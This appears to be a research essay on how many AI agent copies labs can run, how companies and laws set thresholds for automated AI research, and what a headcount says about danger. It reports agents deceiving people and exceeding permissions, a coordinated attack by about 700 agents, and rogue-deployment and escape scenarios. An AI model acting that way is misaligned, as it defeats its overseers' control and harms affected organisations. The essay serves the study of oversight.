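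Even the middle column isn't purely about one agent's skill. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe replacing a group of people, which would take copies that could work together. Their cost limits also restrict how many copies they can count.

The thresholds in the last column apply only to AI research, which leaves a large gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without needing to speed up AI progress. In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of ordinary AI workers could spread through the economy while research continued at its usual pace.

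Other parts of the frameworks partly address this. Anthropic has a separate threshold that depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have a moderate ability to pursue goals and act covertly. Google DeepMind watches for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out it "significantly undermining human control". This describes a single model, although the company may consider the scale of deployment when it decides how much risk remains after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists self-replication and resistance to shutdown among OpenAI's "research" categories, which don't have High and Critical levels.

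### How companies decide whether they have crossed a threshold

During 2026, Anthropic's evidence shifted from what its models could do towards how fast its research was moving. In February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on its own sets of research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. And METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

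Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives two reasons for judging the risk from automated research to be low. The model was still much less capable than Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The second reason is reassuring only if the trend is safe, and estimates of the trend were rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists estimated speed-ups by a factor of at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card, about 1.7 in another, and then 1.9 from METR.

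That last figure comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, described in the previous section. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmark scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

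The evidence is consistent with a speed-up of two but doesn't establish it. With the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's example, a speed-up of 1.9 would mean a 65-fold improvement in a year. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would mean an improvement of between 27-fold and 470-fold.

The dispute over the threshold began with Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models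 hadn't. Cotra concluded from METR's later study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. A day later, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

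Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the system card's other risk judgements but not this one. METR's estimate came from a period when Anthropic was using an unreleased system called Model 4, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of its predecessor, Model 3. Since the two are fairly close in ability, Mowshowitz doesn't see how Anthropic could be confident that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold. The complaint is fair, but it may not be possible to say which model crossed the threshold, because the pace of a company's research depends on all the models it uses, how many copies of each it runs, and its staff and chips. The filing applies the threshold to the company as a whole, which fits the definition better.

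The drawback of this approach is that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's forecasts. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

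Measuring the pace also takes time. Benchmark scores for a new model reflect research that people and agents did months earlier. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. This is presumably why the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, pursue ambitious security projects and publish its findings, with at least one outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, but it says it can't commit to following them alone.

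OpenAI has published less about how it judges self-improvement. It assessed GPT-5 in 2025 using task scores, including how often the model could reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, criticises the GPT-5.5 system card for having an outside evaluator for every tracked risk except self-improvement. METR did evaluate the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. For hacking, OpenAI has combined test results with expert judgement, and it recently concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It now also publishes how much AI its researchers use and how often its agents complete research tasks, which would be better evidence for the fivefold speed-up than a coding test score.

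Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress as well as test results. It reasons that a company can underestimate how hard criminals will work to get dangerous help from a model, but nobody is likely to work harder than Google at using Google's models for AI research. This is a sensible argument for measuring real use. However, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

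### METR's assessment of whole companies

METR has also tried assessing companies instead of models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, investigates whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI.

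METR grouped the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

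METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially in the following months. The Hugging Face attack came four months after the assessment ended, though OpenAI itself had launched the agents in that attack.

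Assessing a company has a clear advantage when the danger comes from the number of AI copies. An assessor who returns every few months can ask how many copies are running, what they have access to and how quickly staff could shut them down. METR thinks this approach is much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release.

The pilot was voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn without anyone being told, and participants could redact private information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

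### Training compute and revenue in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

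Training compute is a rough guide to the number of copies, because the chips that trained a model can also run it. If a developer trained a model right at California's compute threshold, using about 20 tokens of text per weight as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends, it would use about 18 trillion tokens. The training compute would be enough to run about 200,000 copies at human speed for a year. If the developer instead trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text, the training compute would stay the same, but the number of copies would rise to 2 million. The law would treat both models alike, regardless of how many more chips the developer bought afterwards.

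Revenue is a rough guide too, since a company with many paying customers must be running many copies for them. It is a poor guide for a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses nearly all its chips for research, as in AI 2027.

EU rules come closest to counting copies. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than training compute. Under an annex to the AI Act, it must consider the number of users and the model's autonomy and "scalability", among other criteria. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use a model. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists rapid inference and parallelisation among the possible sources of systemic risk. These are almost exactly the dangers of speed and numbers, but the code sets no numerical threshold at which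 a company has to act.

SB 53 deals more with what happens inside companies. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. However, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a million copies each stole $2,000 in unrelated thefts, they would do $2 billion of damage, but it isn't clear that the thefts would count as a single incident.

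California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so it matters which promises go into the legal document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, has a tier for loss of control. But OpenAI uses a different document, its Preparedness Framework, for internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises that framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployments.

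### Proposals to open up internal use

Some proposals would let outsiders find out how many agents a company runs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a federal law. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess risks before deploying a new frontier model internally, and a regulator could block the deployment. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. They could presumably see how many agents were running and on what hardware, but the summary doesn't mention any duty to publish those numbers.

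Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an AI safety research agenda agreed in Singapore, call for better ways to monitor groups of agents after deployment, mainly to detect coordinated misuse and shut it down. Monitoring agents in the outside world wouldn't reveal how many a developer was running in its own datacentres.

Anthropic promises to include in its risk reports any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but doesn't say how many copies count as large-scale. It also plans to log all its critical AI development, and a company with such logs could probably work out how many research agents it had run and for how long.

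OpenAI's figures on its researchers' daily use of AI are the nearest thing to a public disclosure, but they don't include the total number of agents or the share of the company's chips used to run them.

Companies could object that publishing such numbers would help their competitors. McCandlish's argument for secrecy is strongest for research methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a count of agents, which would show how much computing power a company gives to automated research but not what makes the agents productive. A company that considered even the count too sensitive to publish could report it privately, and in California the quarterly summaries on internal use would be an obvious place to do so.

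## How well does a headcount of AI workers indicate danger?

A headcount of AI workers estimates the size of the population, which tests of a single agent don't measure, but a headcount alone is a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that in October 2025 OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people. The attack on Hugging Face nine months later involved about 700 agents, one ten-thousandth of that number.

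Epoch AI points out that seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But an employer can tell its staff what to work on and expect most of them to finish it. To use the headcount as a sign of danger, an analyst has to estimate how much of the AI workers' labour could go into one harmful project.

### What the 7 million leaves out

The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, which were a small part of the work in the economy. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports AI agents' scores on a benchmark of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

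Success on these projects didn't fall as they got longer, so we can't use a time horizon to estimate the missing share. Models took minutes to finish some coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Agents also need help with long tasks. OpenAI found that, in the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers' agents completed successfully. Failures can also be hard to notice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of a set of office tasks, and that stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources.

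Newer models haven't removed the problem. None of the six that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. Even high scores on such tests would leave some doubt, because benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

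Judging danger by headcount also means assuming that two workers achieve twice as much as one. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, criticizes standard growth models for a similar assumption, that doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), he argues that limits on dividing and recombining research could delay or even prevent a runaway acceleration.

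Putting all 7 million workers on one project would take every chip that OpenAI uses to run models, leaving none to serve customers. AI 2027 projects that a leading company would use only about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers in 2027, because a larger share would leave too few chips for their experiments.

That share can change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. If a project with 1% of a company's AI labour grew at that pace while the total stayed the same, it could have more than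 half within six months.

The headcount includes every copy, whatever it is trying to do. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July never joined the message board, so they added nothing to the attack.

### An illustrative calculation

The table below reduces the 7 million workers by a percentage for each of these omissions. All the percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result can vary. In the hypothetical project, copies inside a company work together against its wishes.

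| Assumption | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the necessary work that AI can do | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of that work it finishes without human help | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of the chips available for this project | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those copies that pursue the common goal | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| Workers left, out of 7 million | About 50 | 56,000 | 2.5 million |
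| Parallelisation penalty, λ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Output, compared with one worker | 5 times | 2,100 times | 2.5 million times |

A few of these numbers have some support. The top two rows multiply to 2.5% in the low case, which matches the best result on the freelance projects at the benchmark's launch, and to 16% in the middle case, which matches the best result in July 2026. The rows have to be multiplied for this comparison because an agent that can't do a project and one that gives up halfway both fail the benchmark. The middle value for the common goal is close to the share of agents on the July message board that joined the attack. The high case is a guess about a much better model with few restrictions.

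The penalty λ comes last because it depends on how many workers remain. In the middle case, 56,000 workers achieve about 2,100 times as much as one worker (56,000^0.7).

The high result is about 500,000 times the low one, even though all three cases start from the same 7 million workers. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that figure runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. If the low case started from the bottom of that interval and the high case from the top, the low result would be less than 2 and the high result more than 100 million.

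Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most. Each row of the next table keeps the others at their middle values.

| What changes | Output, compared with one worker |
|---|---|
| λ, from 0.4 to 1 | 80 to 56,000 |
| Starting headcount, from 400,000 to 300 million | 280 to 29,000 |
| Share of chips, from 1% to 50% | 420 to 6,500 |
| Share of copies with the common goal, from 3% to 100% | 290 to 3,400 |
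| Share of work finished unaided, from 2.5% to 72% | 570 to 6,000 |

How well the work divides among the copies matters more than the 750-fold uncertainty in the headcount. If the copies are looking for weaknesses in thousands of separate companies, λ is close to 1 and almost all of the 56,000 workers count. If they are jointly designing a new model, they may achieve little more than a good research group. For judging danger, a clearer idea of what the copies would be doing is probably more useful than a better headcount.

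Multiplication can underestimate or overestimate the danger. It treats the AI's work as a random mixture of tasks, but a group of agents could choose a plan that suits its skills, as hackers do. A plan might also need one skill that the AI lacks completely, and then even 56,000 workers couldn't carry it out unless they got a person to do that part, by hiring or tricking them. The discounts also aren't independent, because a more skilled model would probably need less help and coordinate better, which would shrink several discounts together.

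The calculation also combines a headcount for GPT-5 with results from later models, which might need more or fewer chips per worker.

### Counting speed twice

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is the number of human workdays completed per day, so it already includes the copies' speed. Multiplying it by 50 on the claim that AI can think 50 times as fast as a person would count speed twice and give 350 million workers, which is 50 times too many. If each copy did 50 people's work, there would be 140,000 copies.

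Speed still matters because it avoids the parallelisation penalty. In the middle case, 1,120 copies working at 50 times human speed would have the same throughput as 56,000 workers at human speed. With λ at 0.7, the fast copies would achieve about 6,800 times as much as one human-speed worker, while the 56,000 workers would achieve about 2,100 times as much. The 50-fold speed-up therefore gives about a threefold gain, which would be smaller in practice because running copies that fast lowers the total output of the chips.

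Counts of agents' hours, by contrast, need adjusting for how much an agent achieves in an hour. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, however much it gets done. The figure would amount to a quadrupling of OpenAI's research staff only if an agent's day were as useful as a researcher's. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and expects the pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

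That measured ratio is also far below what the chips could support. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people in total. If all these employees used agents at OpenAI's August rate, they would have about 31,000 full-time agents, whereas OpenAI's chips alone could supply millions of AI workers.

### Populations outside a company's control

A company's chips limit the number of copies it can run, but escaped copies might be able to get more chips. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early paper on testing whether models can replicate by themselves, treats the size of the population as a danger in itself, because even crude attacks could do serious harm if enough copies carried them out. Escaped copies could also pay to run faster or train better successors. The paper concludes that the risks would then be much harder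 to bound, which makes it difficult to use a headcount as a limit.

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a separate scenario based on AI 2027, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and grow to about 100,000 by November. If they started from one copy, the population would have to double every eight or nine days. Early in 2027 a stronger model leaks, replaces most of them and brings the total to about a million.

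The scenario also divides the population by goal, which most headcounts don't do. About 70% of the rogue AIs try to earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and only 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000, want to cause destruction. The others could still do harm, through fraud for example, but they wouldn't necessarily help the 3,000.

A population of 100,000 escaped copies would need about 20,000 H100s if they used chips as efficiently as OpenAI and each did one person's work around the clock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so the copies would need a little over 0.1% of them. But OpenAI gets that efficiency by serving many sessions from the same set of weights. If every escaped copy had to rent its own server with eight H100s, the population would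 need 800,000 chips, or 5% of the world's supply.

Running the million copies of early 2027 on separate servers would take 8 million chips, more than the five largest American developers combined were using at the end of 2025. A rogue population would therefore have to share large servers to grow that far, and large servers are easier to find and shut down than small ones. The size of the population depends on how many chips it can get unnoticed, which a headcount of a company's own workers doesn't help to estimate.

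### How earlier projections have turned out

AI 2027 published its compute forecast in April 2025, and some of it can now be checked. It predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

Their estimate for the leading company was equally accurate. They put its share at 9% of the world's supply, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, for the period from July 2025 to February 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

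| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These later figures are estimates too. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often infers computing power from electrical power or spending, with some guesswork. OpenAI's figure is among the most certain because the company has published its power capacity.

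AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute mostly on pace with the forecast, with one possible exception. Its best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Headcounts like Karnofsky's start from the computing power of one training run, so they will miss most of the growth in the workforce if companies add chips without making their largest training runs any bigger.

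The forecasters were less accurate about what this computing power would do for research. AI Futures Project judged that overall progress by the end of 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it scored the speed-up of AI research at just 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. Its help then grew at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. They said the 17% score did not mean that AI was giving only 17% of the predicted speed-up.

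By August 2026 the forecasters put the overall pace at 70 to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of them estimated that AI was helping programmers at AI companies work about twice as fast. The evidence ranged from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate, to an Anthropic staff survey in which the average answer was 4 times.

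AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's later study of Anthropic found the same factor for the rise in benchmark scores, but that rise also had other causes, and AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. The scenario's forecast for research now looks much closer to reality than it did in February, though an exact match would be partly luck.

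*Counting AGIs* cites an older projection by Tom Davidson, who expected that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, each producing ten words a second. Together, the copies would write about 3.4 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI was producing 19 trillion tokens a day on the chips it used to run models. The figures cover different sets of chips, but Davidson was right to expect millions of copies.

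Leopold Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reached human level, and expected them to run at ten times human speed or more soon afterwards. Li and Bye's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents for the whole industry includes that number. But Aschenbrenner meant workers that could replace people, and no model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Forecasters have predicted the number of chips fairly well, but they have been worse at predicting what the AI running on them could do.

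### What a headcount is still good for

The best argument for headcounts is that they can rule out some takeover scenarios. If all the chips in the world could run only 10,000 human-level copies, Karnofsky's scenario of a hostile population as large as a country would be impossible, regardless of the copies' goals. Capacity for millions of copies would remove that objection. But a low headcount rules out the scenario only if the copies have ordinary human skills. Epoch AI describes its approach as a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because future models will also do things that no person can.

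Anyone can also update a headcount without access to a model. Epoch AI based its figure of 7 million workers on an estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74 million by December 2025, which gives 11 million workers by the same method if nothing else changed.

Governments can use a headcount as a warning years before they can use a test. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach at least about ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Governments can therefore expect OpenAI's AI workforce to grow more than fivefold in two years, though nobody can yet test the models that will run on those chips.

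However, the headcount is too uncertain for a government to use easily as a trigger for regulation. The interval for OpenAI's AI workers spans a factor of 750, while the interval for its chips spans less than a factor of two. A rule that applied above 10 million AI workers might cover OpenAI already, or not for years, depending on how many tokens the regulator thought a day's work took.

The more serious weakness of a headcount is that it doesn't measure the agents' intent or how well people control them, and a better estimate wouldn't fix this. A company that monitors all its agents and can stop them in minutes has the same headcount as one with the same chips and no monitoring. A low headcount isn't reassuring either, as the 700 agents showed.

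### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful measurement for the headcount would be how many tokens AI uses to produce a day's worth of accepted work, across many kinds of jobs and not just software. The freelance benchmark could provide some of this data, since its organisers already know how long each project took a professional and how much each agent could spend. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, so model use cost at most about $950 per accepted project.

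People would have to judge the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge ranked models in nearly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 2.3. One of GPT-5.5's attractive pictures of a bathroom came from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client had asked for, and a judge would discover this only by opening the file. A headcount based on automated grading could easily be more than twice as high as it should be.

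The calculation above depends most on λ. To estimate it more precisely, evaluators would need to test groups of different sizes on hacking, research and persuasion separately, because the work divides differently in each.

To indicate what share of chips goes to each use, companies could report agent-hours by purpose. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is a start, but a company would also need to report how many agent-hours people or monitoring software reviewed and how long it takes to stop every agent.

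The share of copies that would join a harmful project is the hardest quantity to measure. Evaluators could plant an unauthorised message board in a test environment and count how many agents use it, how many refuse and how many report it to a person. Repeating this with different tasks and instructions would at least replace the guess of 3% to 100% with observed rates. Those rates might not hold in a real emergency, particularly if the agents recognised that they were being tested.
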